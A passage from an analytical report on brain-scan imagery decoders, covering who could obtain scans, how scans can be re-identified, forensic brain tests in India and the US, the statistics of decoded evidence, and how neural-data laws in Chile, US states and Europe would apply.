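Ligthart and colleagues distinguish structural scans, such as ordinary MRI and CT, which show the brain's anatomy, from functional ones, such as fMRI and EEG, which measure its activity. Most hospital scans are structural. No future software could recover a mental picture from a structural scan, because it doesn't record brain activity. Structural scans can still reveal other things, and Chandler mentions research linking changes in the volume of certain brain areas to the severity of phantom limb pain.

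| Stored recording | Usual source | Use to an imagery decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI or CT | Hospital diagnosis | None |
| fMRI during a simple task, such as tapping fingers | Planning for brain surgery, research | Little, apart from stray thoughts |
| fMRI at rest | Research archives | May contain daydreams, but nobody has reconstructed one |
| fMRI while viewing known pictures | Vision research | Can train a decoder for that person |
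| fMRI during cued imagery | A few small studies | Works with current decoders |
| EEG from a consumer headset | Wellness and gaming companies | Too coarse for pictures so far |

Archives can lower the risk by releasing only a summary of each functional scan, which is all that many studies need. One such summary is a table showing how closely the activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. A picture decoder could not use this table because it leaves out the moment-by-moment readings.

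### Who could get them

| Who | Route to a usable scan | Main limit today |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Scanning patients and keeping the records | Confidentiality, and few functional scans |
| Universities | Scanning volunteers | Ethics boards and consent forms |
| Public research collections | Receiving scans from many studies | Access contracts, which cannot recall copies |
| Neurotechnology companies | Selling headsets and storing the recordings | Poor signals |
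| Insurers | Requesting medical records or rewarding customers for a scan | No decoder that would help them |
| Employers | Making a job or promotion depend on a scan | Scanner costs and unreliable results |
| Police and courts | Seeking existing records or scanning a suspect | Rules against self-incrimination, and unreliable results |
| Thieves | Stealing files or buying them from someone with access | The need for a decoder that fits the victim |

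In hospitals, the most common risk is probably an employee or contractor who misuses their access. According to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026), NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred only 409 to the privacy regulator. Those figures cover patient data in general, and nothing suggests that anyone was looking for brain scans, but a working decoder would give people a new reason to look for them.

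Insurers and employers could usually get brain scans by asking for them. Chandler points out that they could fairly easily induce cooperation by offering a discount on insurance or access to a wellness service, or by making a job depend on it. Chandler therefore thinks it is a mistake to dismiss ethical worries on the grounds that decoders need a cooperative person. People who depend on a medical device that records their brain activity also have good reason to cooperate, and they need protection too.

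Companies that sell headsets already collect brain recordings from the public. InoSMI's *Антиутопия близко* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, reports that the Neurorights Foundation reviewed the privacy policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that more than half explicitly allowed them to share users' personal data with third parties. These recordings are a poor source of mental pictures, but they could still be used in other ways, for example by a lawyer arguing that a headset's owner was alert at the time of an accident.

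A thief would face more obstacles than others who could obtain brain scans. The best imagery decoders work on the person they were trained on, so a stolen scan is most useful with that person's trained decoder or the scans needed to build one. The thief would also need to know when the person was imagining something. Research datasets often contain all of this, because other scientists need it to repeat the analysis.

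### The case for open archives

Few laboratories could afford to scan someone for 40 hours to test each new idea. Sharing scans lets many teams use the same recordings, as they have with the Natural Scenes Dataset, and lets one team combine several datasets, as Huo and colleagues did.

Sharing scans also helps scientists catch mistakes. Because the original scans were public, Shirakawa and colleagues were able to show that a decoder could produce convincing pictures from scrambled data. If companies or police forces kept their scans and decoders secret, outsiders could not run the same check. Closing the archives would therefore protect volunteers but make it harder to find errors in decoders that might one day be used on anyone.

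The main weakness of sharing is that it relies on recipients keeping their promises. In April 2026 someone advertised health data from UK Biobank, whose resting scans helped train one of the decoders for strangers, in three listings on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China's Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reports that the breach affected 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank told its participants that three academic institutions had received the data legitimately, that Alibaba had quickly removed the listings, and that nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank's collection includes MRI scans, but it is unclear whether the listed files did.

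UK Biobank had already moved from sending out files to having approved researchers work on a cloud platform. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) concerns data that someone took off that platform in breach of the access agreement. So a secure platform protects volunteers only if it also stops users from exporting individual records. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, UK Biobank paused access for all researchers, including honest ones, while it investigated.

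### How a scan can be traced to a person

The listed data contained no names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. That gives some protection, but The Next Web notes that a Guardian investigation had already found de-identified UK Biobank data exposed online dozens of times. Someone who knows a few facts about a volunteer, such as the dates of two operations, may be able to pick out the right record, and brain scans add two more clues.

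A structural head scan can identify a person because it records the skin as well as the brain, so software can draw the face from it. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, photographed 84 volunteers who had had MRI scans and used face-recognition software to match the photographs to the scans. The software ranked the right scan first for 83% of them. Decoders cannot use the structural scan, but archives usually release it with the functional scans because researchers need it to align them. Someone who matched the face to a photograph could therefore put a name to the functional scans, which a decoder can use.

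Archives "deface" scans by deleting or blurring the face, which makes the people scanned harder to identify. In a 2021 study, Schwarz and colleagues used face-recognition software to match scans of 157 volunteers to their photographs. The software matched 97% of them before defacing and 28% to 38% after popular defacing programs were used, partly because some of the face remained. Replacing the face with an average one worked about as well as the best of these programs and tended to disturb later brain measurements less. These methods make a casual match much harder, but they don't guarantee anonymity.

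The second clue is the brain's pattern of connections. Emily Finn and colleagues showed in 2015 how this works, using scans of 126 people:

1. Divide the brain into 268 regions and record the activity of each during a scan.
2. For every pair of regions, calculate how closely their activity rises and falls together. This gives 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 numbers per person.
3. Do the same with a second scan from another day.
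4. Match each scan to the one from the other day whose numbers are most similar.

Matching two brain scans from the same person succeeded more than 90% of the time when people were resting in both. It was less accurate when they were doing different things in the two scans. Finding a match among many thousands of people would also be harder.

Defacing a scan does not hide its connection pattern, and neither does sharing only the summary table, because the table records that pattern. Adding enough noise to hide the pattern would spoil much of the research that needs it. However, a connection pattern is not enough to identify a stranger. The person searching must already have another functional scan of someone they can name, so the method is most useful to an organisation that holds both named and anonymous scans, such as a hospital with access to a research archive.

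A reconstructed image might help to identify the person whose brain was scanned. In a bachelor's thesis, *Identification of subjects from reconstructed images*, Mercier (2023) trained a classifier on pictures reconstructed from the brain scans of five volunteers who had been looking at photographs. Given new reconstructions, it named the right volunteer 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test used only 50 pictures, and Mercier notes that the reconstruction software may have introduced the differences between volunteers. The result is weak evidence about people outside the study, but it suggests that removing someone's name from their decoded pictures may not make that person anonymous.

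### Brain recordings in criminal investigations

Police and lawyers already use brain recordings, although none of the cases below involved decoding an imagined picture. Most of the tests check whether a person recognises something investigators present to them.

Indian police have used a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS) since the 2000s. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for signs that they experienced the events (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026). In 2008, an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, relying partly on her BEOS result. She had sat in silence and heard statements such as "I got arsenic from the shop", and the software indicated "experiential knowledge" of the murder (Murphy and Rissman,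 *Evidence of memory from brain data*, 2020).

InoSMI reports that police have used BEOS in hundreds of cases and that the method lacks support from the international scientific community. According to the Indian government's answer in Lok Sabha's *Committee on Brain Mapping* (2011), forensic laboratories in three states tested 443 people between 2008 and early 2011, 269 of them in Maharashtra. In May 2007, the government's forensic directorate appointed experts to review the method, but it dissolved their committee a year later.

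In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing a suspect to take a related brain-wave test breached the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, and that the results could not be admitted as evidence on their own. Suspects may still take the test if they consent before a magistrate. In late 2022, however, police headquarters in the state of Karnataka asked all investigating officers to use BEOS, as South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* (2022) reports. South First's *Karnataka cops finally solve 18-month-old gold theft case* (2023) credits the use of BEOS and a polygraph with helping officers there solve a stalled case the next year.

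Chandler explains why some suspects in India ask for an unproven brain test. Many people fear police beatings or false accusations, and suspects who cannot get bail may wait years for trial. In one case, a man accused of sexual assault volunteered for any scientific investigation, and the court later criticised the police for letting the real culprit escape while the accused man spent three years in jail. A ban on all brain tests would remove an option that some innocent people want, though that option is worth having only if the test works.

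The best-known American method, brain fingerprinting, tests for the P300, a change in voltage that begins about 0.3 seconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. The person sees three kinds of item mixed together: details only someone involved in the crime should know, details the person certainly knows, and irrelevant ones. If their response to the crime details is more like their response to the familiar items than to the irrelevant ones, the software classifies them as having the knowledge.

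Lawrence Farwell, who invented Brain Fingerprinting, has published studies with no wrong classifications. Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, tested the method independently on 31 students and 17 men on parole, using real events from their lives. Of the 26 people who lacked the relevant knowledge and received a definite result, two were wrongly classified as having it. The test gave a correct, definite answer for only eight of the 17 parolees, partly because some could not complete it. The sample is small, but the method did much worse on the parolees, who are closer than the students to the people police would test.

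Such tests can also affect a case without reaching a jury. James Grinder pleaded guilty to rape and murder after brain fingerprinting implicated him. American courts have rejected the method as evidence, and Chandler notes that the accused were the ones trying to introduce it. A suspect facing a decoded picture might likewise plead guilty because they expect others to believe it, even if a judge would exclude it.

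Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System*, describes other legal uses of brain images, including structural scans offered at sentencing to show brain damage and PET scans (which use a radioactive tracer) offered to prove injury. Andrew also lists companies developing lie detection with fMRI, and warns that many of these technologies have not been validated enough for forensic use. A scan that shows a tumour is much easier to defend than one said to show a lie, because doctors can check the tumour in other ways.

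Murphy and Rissman stress that whoever designs a recognition test must already know something about the crime, and that no existing brain test reconstructs a memory without a cue. An imagery decoder that could do so would let police look for facts they did not have. It would be far more useful to them and far more intrusive, and they would have less to check the result against.

### The UN Secretary-General's report

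UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed these practices in a report to the General Assembly, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351). The report is dated 27 August 2026 but drew wide attention only in October. Guterres wrote that neurotechnology "raises profound human rights challenges" in this setting (quoted in Klawans, 2026, *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology*).

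Inside BCI counts ten recommendations to governments and sets out five in detail:

- Prohibit compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in justice, including decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories.
- Prohibit its use for torture or social control, and exclude neural data from evidence if officials obtained it through torture or by violating freedom of thought.
- Require free, informed and revocable consent, with access to an independent lawyer, and scrutinise any claim of consent especially strictly.
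- Require independent scientific review of any such evidence before a court admits it.
- Treat neural data as highly sensitive personal data, with clear limits on its sale, reuse and sharing.

The wording of the first recommendation suits imagery decoding well because it covers decoders that "claim" to read thoughts, so police could not escape the ban by admitting that their decoder works badly. The data recommendation also applies outside the courts. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports a warning that governments could access recordings from gaming and wellness headsets, or that someone could introduce them in legal proceedings.

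The recommendations are not binding and have no timetable. They still let a suspect agree to a scan, so how well the consent rule protects suspects depends on the judges who apply it. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, is working with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime to assess the opportunities and risks of neurotechnology for law enforcement.

### When the picture is wrong, or means something else

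The generative prior could add the most incriminating detail to a decoded picture. If a decoder recovered only a person in a kitchen with one arm raised, the generator might put a knife in the hand, and an investigator looking into a stabbing could mistake the knife for evidence.

Even an accurate decoded image would not show whether it came from a memory, a fear, a scene from a film or a plan. If police had just asked a man about a fire, he might picture one because they mentioned it.

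People sincerely remember events that did not happen, or confuse something they heard with something they saw. A perfect decoder would reproduce these false memories. Murphy and Rissman add that testing can change the memory being tested, since repeated questioning may strengthen a faint memory or make a person more confident in it. A suspect scanned after days of interrogation might picture the crime scene vividly because of the interrogation.

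Plans raise a further problem because nobody can check in advance whether a person will carry them out. If police detained a man because a decoder showed him attacking someone, and he then attacked no one, they could claim to have prevented an attack. Chandler warns that predictions about a person can also become self-fulfilling. If an employer treated a worker's decoded image of violence as a threat, the worker might be moved, watched and shunned, and become angry as a result. The employer might then think the decoder had been right.

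A court often most needs to know a person's past state of mind, but Murphy and Rissman see no clear way to detect this directly. A decoder might one day show that a defendant remembers a gun, but it would not show whether the defendant had believed the gun was empty.

### What a 78% match would prove

Suppose police think there is a 10% chance that a suspect has been inside a burgled house. They ask about the burglary during a scan, and the decoder produces a picture that matches the living room. Assume that such a match appears 78% of the time when the suspect has been there and 22% of the time when he has not. These figures borrow MIRAGE's overall score on imagined items, which is generous. The chance that he has been there is then

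(0.78 × 0.10) / (0.78 × 0.10 + 0.22 × 0.90) = 0.078 / 0.276 ≈ 28%

If police scanned 100 such suspects, about 28 would match, and about 20 of those would never have entered the house. A match nearly triples the probability that a suspect entered the house, but the suspect is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. For a match to raise that probability from 10% to 90% with the same hit rate, the decoder would have to falsely match less than 1% of people who had never entered the house.

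Repeating the scan would help only if the errors in the two scans were independent. If the generator tends to produce images of living rooms, or the suspect keeps picturing a similar room of his own, a second match would add little.

The real figure would probably be well below 28%, partly because MIRAGE's raters chose between two reconstructions, while a detective has only one and must decide whether it matches. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements, someone who scores 78% in a two-way test would be right about 71% of the time when judging one picture at a time. With 71% hits and 29% false matches, the same initial suspicion rises only to about 21%.

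Another reason is that innocent people can picture the scene too. Suppose a guilty suspect imagines the living room 90% of the time when asked about it, and an innocent one who has seen police photographs does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that the original 78% and 22% are now the chances that the decoder reports a match when a suspect is and isn't imagining the room. It would then report a match for 72% of guilty suspects and 56% of innocent ones, so a match would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to only about 13%. Improving the decoder would not help much, because even a perfect one would report a match for 60% of innocent suspects.

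Police would also lack the conditions under which MIRAGE achieved its score. They might have no training scans from the suspect, who could be frightened, tired, moving or thinking about something else. Chandler asks whether a person's motive for deceiving a researcher resembles their motive in a real interrogation. Andrew adds that brain-imaging studies have often underrepresented ethnic minorities and people with disabilities, so a decoder might make more errors on some suspects than on others.

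Nobody could measure those errors in real cases either, because a court would not have even a memorised picture to compare with the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues treat the difference between the memorised picture and the mental image as a systematic bias, which averaging would not remove. They applied a ten-item reporting checklist to ten imagery studies and found that none reported every item in a form that others could fully check. Imagery decoding is therefore a long way from the independent validation that Guterres recommends.

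If a detective who knows what the house looks like picks the closest of several decoded images, the match partly reflects the detective's knowledge. Police could reduce this problem by asking someone who knows nothing about the case to choose which of several photographs of similar rooms the images match, much as a fair identity parade includes people who resemble the suspect.

### How reliable an inference must be

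Chandler argues that serious uses of brain data need not require near certainty, because people already judge one another's minds by unreliable methods. Jurors watch how a witness behaves, but they are more likely to believe some witnesses for irrelevant reasons such as attractiveness. If a brain-based test were more accurate than this, refusing to use it could also cause injustice. Chandler therefore compares each test with the method it would replace.

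Even a more accurate test might be a bad idea. It could be too expensive for most defendants, or too technical for a lawyer to question the expert effectively. Chandler also mentions the objection that such tests would replace a familiar way of judging people with an opaque one run by experts.

The required reliability also depends on what happens when the inference is wrong. Let p be the chance that the inference is correct, F the harm of acting on it if it is false, and M the harm of ignoring it if it is true. Acting does less expected harm than ignoring it when

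p > F / (F + M)

According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court needs the probability of guilt to be above 10/11, or about 91%, to convict. If a doctor thinks leaving a patient in pain is nine times as bad as giving an unnecessary dose of a safe painkiller, it makes sense to give the dose once the chance of pain exceeds 10%. A brain signal that justifies treatment could therefore be far too weak to justify punishment.

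This is a simplified version of Chandler's point that reliability has to be judged for each use. It leaves out rights, which may forbid a scan however accurate it is. It also assumes that p is known, but for imagery nobody knows it outside a few experiments. Not knowing p may be tolerable for a communication aid, because the user can reject a wrong picture. An employer or insurer has much less excuse, since both have other ways to assess people and neither would bear most of the harm from an error.

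### Judging whether a patient is aware

When doctors use brain recordings to look for awareness in a patient who cannot respond, errors in either direction can be grave. If they miss a patient who is aware, they may withdraw life support, stop explaining what they are doing or give too little pain relief. If they wrongly conclude that a patient is aware, the family may continue treatment that the patient would have refused, or act on apparent answers that were only noise.

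A negative result can prove little. Suppose 20 of 100 unresponsive patients are aware, which is the upper end of the estimate that Kneeland and colleagues cite. Suppose also that a test detects half of them and wrongly detects awareness in 5% of the others.

| Result | Aware | Not aware | Chance that a patient with this result is aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Negative | 10 | 76 | 12% |

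A positive result raises the chance of awareness from 20% to 71%, which is good reason to talk to the patient, treat possible pain and test again. A negative result only lowers it to 12%, so doctors who treated a negative result as proof of unawareness would be wrong about one patient in eight or nine.

Aware patients can fail such a test if, for example, they are asleep, deaf, confused by medication or unable to understand speech because of their injury. A test based on visual imagery could also miss an aware patient with aphantasia, who could try to follow every instruction and still be classified as unresponsive by a decoder trained on seen pictures.

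An image generator would make false positives harder to spot. A yes-or-no test based on imagining tennis can fail by showing no clear difference between the two kinds of scan, but a generator returns a picture whatever the scan contains. Relatives who have waited months for a sign may find it hard to accept that a face or a familiar beach is an artefact. Doctors could check for this by running the same decoder on scans taken when nobody had asked the patient to do anything. If those pictures looked just as convincing, the original picture would be no evidence of awareness.

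Canadian courts have considered neuroscientific evidence in end-of-life decisions without treating it as decisive, according to Guterres's report as described in the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler's research on neuroscientific evidence in law*. That approach is also sensible for imagery decoding, with one refinement. A positive result that survives the checks should count strongly in favour of further care and testing, but a failure to reconstruct a picture should never be a reason to withdraw life support.

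## What protection does existing law give?

Most laws that could protect an imagined picture cover something broader, such as brain activity, health records or personal data. If a woman pictures a lighthouse during several fMRI scans for a company, the company could then hold the raw scans, a decoder trained on them, and the decoder's picture of a lighthouse. It could also hold a false picture, such as a burning house, if the decoder made a mistake. A law may protect some of these things but not others.

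### Chile

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment, Law 21.383, directs legislators to regulate the use of science and technology on people. Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2024), in *Neurorights in the Constitution*, translate its key phrase as "special safeguards for cerebral activity as well as the information deriving from it". A reconstructed picture is information derived from brain activity, so the amendment seems to cover it. But the amendment mostly leaves further rules to later legislation, and Ruiz and colleagues described the follow-up bill in 2024 as still a proposal.

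The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in *Girardi v. Emotiv*. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Insight, an EEG headset that the US company Emotiv sells to consumers. Without a paid licence he could not export his own recordings, which stayed on Emotiv's servers. He argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification, and reuse or sale of his data without permission. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms when he created his account and that it anonymised the data. An appeal court in Santiago rejected his claim, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

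The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the health and customs authorities to check that the sale of the headset and the handling of its data complied with the law. Its reasoning had two main parts:

- Accepting a product's terms is not consent to research. Emotiv had kept anonymised recordings for research, and Chilean law requires specific consent for that.
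- A technology that reaches a part of life that used to be entirely private needs official scrutiny before it goes on sale. The health authority had not assessed the headset because it did not count as a medical device.

Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, see the case as evidence that ordinary data protection law alone cannot deal with brain data. That may be too strong, because the court also relied on existing rules about research consent and on the older constitutional right to privacy. Ruiz and colleagues report that, while politicians were preparing the amendment, some participants had objected that the constitution already protected privacy.

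When applied to imagined pictures, the ruling most clearly protects the raw brain recording. It supports the view that someone who agrees to one use of their scans has not agreed to another. The court did not have to decide whether a decoder trained on someone's recordings must also be deleted. Chilean judgments also formally bind only the parties. Chile's Congress has since passed a general data protection law, which creates a supervisory agency and is due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

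### Colorado and California

In the United States, states have acted faster than the federal government. Colorado was first, when the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added neural data to the sensitive data that organisations covered by the state's privacy act may process only with a person's consent. The bill defines neural data as information from measuring "the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" that a device can process. The legislators wrote in their findings that people who agree to a narrow use of neural data are unlikely to know how much they are sharing, and that the data may reveal things they did not know about themselves. Both findings apply well to imagined pictures.

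The operative wording is less clear. The list of sensitive data names "biological data", defined as data used or intended for identification, but doesn't name neural data. A separate definition says that biological data includes neural data. A company that decodes a named customer's mental images already knows who she is, so it could argue that it is not using her scan to identify anyone. In *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058*, the law firm Hunton reads the definition of neural data as having no identification requirement. The Council of State Governments describes neural data as a subtype of biological data, which leaves the question open. Hunton's reading seems better because the findings present biological and neural data as two separate additions, but courts usually give findings less weight than operative text.

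California's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) avoids this problem by listing neural data directly as sensitive personal information. It uses a similar definition but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this limit was necessary because all human actions arise from the nervous system. Without it, a video of someone waving might count as neural data.

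The features that a decoder predicts from a scan are probably neural data, but the details that an image generator adds come from its training pictures, which are not neural. Under the limit, a company could therefore argue that a finished picture is partly an inference from nonneural information and so not neural data. The argument is weak for the subject of the picture and stronger for a detail such as a surfer's wetsuit. Even if it succeeded, a picture linked to a person would still be personal information, so that person would lose only the extra rights over sensitive data.

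Those extra rights are weaker than Colorado's because Colorado requires consent first, whereas Californians have to ask a business to limit its use of their sensitive information. According to Collins's (2026) testimony for the Neurorights Foundation, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, Californians can also request, correct or delete their neural data, and stop a company from selling or sharing it.

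California's privacy law may also cover the trained decoder. The National Law Review reports that amendments to the state's privacy act clarify that personal information can exist in various formats, including "abstract digital formats" such as AI systems capable of outputting personal information. A decoder trained on one woman's scans to turn her brain activity into pictures seems to fit. If so, she could ask a company to delete its trained weights as well as her scans.

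### Four more states

The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) extends the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act to "neurotechnology data", which includes brain data. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't widen the range of organisations covered. The act still applies only to those that offer genetic testing to consumers or handle genetic data, so a company that decoded mental images but did neither would not be covered.

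LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam* reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broader law in June 2025. The law, in force since July 2026, treats neural data as sensitive. It covers only data from the central nervous system, but that includes brain scans.

Vermont passed two laws in 2026. One of them, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), has been in force since May and recognises rights to "mental and neural data privacy", freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. These rights would cover imagery better than almost any other state law if they could be enforced, but the act contains no definitions, duties or penalties for them. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions. In February, the law firm Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) listed the bill among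 those that would let individuals sue, but the final version doesn't.

Vermont's other law, a new privacy act, is more practical. It requires consent for processing neural data and gives people access to inferences that companies have drawn about them, according to *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The act takes effect on 1 January 2028.

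Delaware's governor signed amendments to the state's privacy act on 2 September 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They classify neural data as sensitive, along with inferences that companies use "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, 2026). A decoded picture that revealed someone's pregnancy would therefore be sensitive even if a court decided that the picture was not neural data.

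Delaware also offers the most useful state protection against a wrongly decoded picture. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026), the amendments put duties on a company that sends a third party a report about someone for use in an important decision, such as one about insurance or a job. A report can be any communication of personal data, which should include a decoded picture. The company must let the person see the data, correct errors and learn who received reports about them in the past 24 months. Its contract with the third party must require that party to tell the person about any adverse decision and, usually, to offer human review where feasible.

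If the decoding company sent the picture of the burning house to an insurer that then refused the woman a policy, she would at least find out why. These duties also cover employment decisions, which the rest of the act largely excludes.

### California's workplace ban

Consent protects workers poorly, because refusing a scan can look suspicious. California's AB 1883, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional state, with no exception for employees who agree (chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). The law covers both government and private employers and should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws signed in 2026 do. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed several bills limiting the use of AI to manage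 and monitor workers, including this one.

The ban would stop an employer from scanning staff to decode what they imagine, since a decoder is an AI tool and needs neural data. It has four weaknesses:

- It protects employees and does not mention job applicants. A federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, stops most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants, but it would reach a decoder only if the employer used it to judge honesty.
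- It bans collecting neural data and does not mention buying scans that someone else collected. A court might treat the purchase as collection, but the text doesn't settle the matter.
- It states that employers may still use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". The sentence is badly built, and an employer might claim that it permits headsets that detect drowsiness.
- It exempts some aircraft and defence work where a federal law, regulation or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

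### US federal rules

No general federal law protects personal data in the United States. Health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and to contractors that handle records for them. They cover an identifiable scan made for a patient's care, and would cover a picture that doctors decoded from it. They don't apply to a wellness company that scans healthy customers, even if its scans are identical. Under HIPAA, a patient who believes a decoded picture is false can ask the hospital to amend the record. The hospital may refuse if it considers the record accurate, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement to the file.

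Most federally funded research on people comes under the Common Rule, which requires informed consent and, for most brain-scanning studies, review by an ethics board. Since January 2019, consent forms for studies that collect identifiable data have had to state whether researchers may remove identifying details and reuse the data without asking again. The Minnesota board approved the Natural Scenes Dataset before this requirement took effect.

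Under the US Common Rule, a laboratory that downloads brain scans without names, and cannot readily work out whose they are, is generally not doing research on human subjects. Its ethics board would not have to ask whether the volunteers had agreed to have their imagined pictures decoded. The agencies behind the rule must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, so they could bring such scans back under the rule.

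In the United States, studies funded by the National Institutes of Health automatically receive a Certificate of Confidentiality, which gives participants strong protection. It generally bars researchers from giving identifiable, sensitive data to police or courts without the participant's consent. If a detective demanded a volunteer's brain scans to run a decoder on them, the university would normally have to refuse.

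The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers some of the companies that HIPAA misses. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as decoding scans after promising not to. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC's rule on notifying people of health data breaches is also likely to apply to neural data. But the FTC cannot regulate medical devices directly, and it has to assess unfairness and deception case by case. A company that clearly disclosed its decoding in its terms would be harder to pursue.

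### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention neural data, but it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes a named person's raw scan and a picture decoded from it. An organisation needs a legal basis to process either one and must tell the person what it is doing with the data.

Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A hospital scan is clearly health data. A volunteer's scan in a vision experiment probably is too, because the regulation's preamble counts information from examining a part of the body as health data. Someone could object, though, that such a scan reveals nothing about the volunteer's health.

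In EU law, how strictly a decoded picture is protected depends on what it shows. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category, which gets stricter protection, even if it reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. For example, publishing the name of a person's partner can reveal sexual orientation. On that reasoning, a decoded sexual fantasy would get the stricter protection, but an imagined beach might not. California's definition instead covers information according to where it came from, whatever it shows.

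The GDPR probably protects people against false pictures better than any US law does. In 2023 the same court ruled, in a case involving Meta, that the stricter protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so it covers a false picture of a fantasy as well as a true one. People can also require an organisation to correct inaccurate data and to restrict its use of the data while it checks. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that their data is accurate, so the woman with the lighthouse could argue that the company should have to show that she imagined a burning house. The company might answer that its file accurately records what the software produced, but that answer would fail if the company used the picture as a record of what she had imagined.

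The regulation can also apply to a trained decoder. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A regression fitted to one person's voxels is a much clearer case than a large language model, because it describes how that person's brain responds to pictures. If the company can still link the weights to that person, they are probably personal data. It would be much harder to apply the regulation to a model trained on hundreds of people and designed to remove individual differences.

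France also limits brain imaging directly. Since 2011 its Civil Code has allowed the technique only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court, and a 2021 reform excluded functional imaging, which includes fMRI, from the courts. A French company therefore could not sell imagery decoding by fMRI as entertainment. People must be told the purpose of a scan and consent in writing beforehand, and they can withdraw consent at any time. These rules protect imagery well because they restrict the scan itself, though they still allow scans for research.

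Moreira and Vilaça describe a short, binding statute in the Argentine province of Misiones that protects neural activity, neurodata and mental autonomy. They found no specific law in force in Brazil.

### Applying the laws to the four items

The table assumes that the organisation holding the data is covered by the law and can link the data to a person. Courts have ruled on very few of these points, so most entries are interpretations of the legal text.

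| Jurisdiction | Raw scan | Trained decoder | Reconstructed picture | False picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Protected | Unclear | Probably protected as derived information | Probably protected, with deletion the likeliest remedy |
| Colorado | Sensitive, with some doubt about the wording | Unclear | Personal data, probably sensitive | Correction or deletion |
| California | Sensitive | Probably personal information | Personal information, probably sensitive | Correction or deletion |
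| Connecticut | Sensitive | Unclear | Personal data, probably sensitive | Correction or deletion |
| Delaware, from 2027 | Sensitive | Unclear | Sensitive if it reveals a listed category | Correction, plus notice of adverse decisions |
| Vermont, from 2028 | Sensitive | Unclear | Personal data, probably sensitive | Correction or deletion |
| Montana | Covered only if the holder also handles genetic data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
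| US federal rules | Covered in health care and funded research | No specific rule | Covered if part of a health record | Patient may request an amendment |
| European Union | Personal data, probably health data | Personal data if linked to a person | Personal data, sensitive if its content is | Same protection as a true picture, plus correction |
| France | EU rules, plus limits on who may scan and why | EU rules | EU rules | EU rules, and no fMRI evidence from court experts |

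Existing law protects raw scans most clearly and decoders least. This is a serious gap, because a right to delete scans protects people much less if the company can keep a decoder trained on them.

Most of these laws let people correct a mistake, but correction works best when someone can check the facts, as with a wrong address. If the decoded picture is false, the woman can only say what she imagined, and no one can check it. A right to deletion would serve her better, since she would not have to prove anything about her own mind.

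### Where imagery is left unprotected

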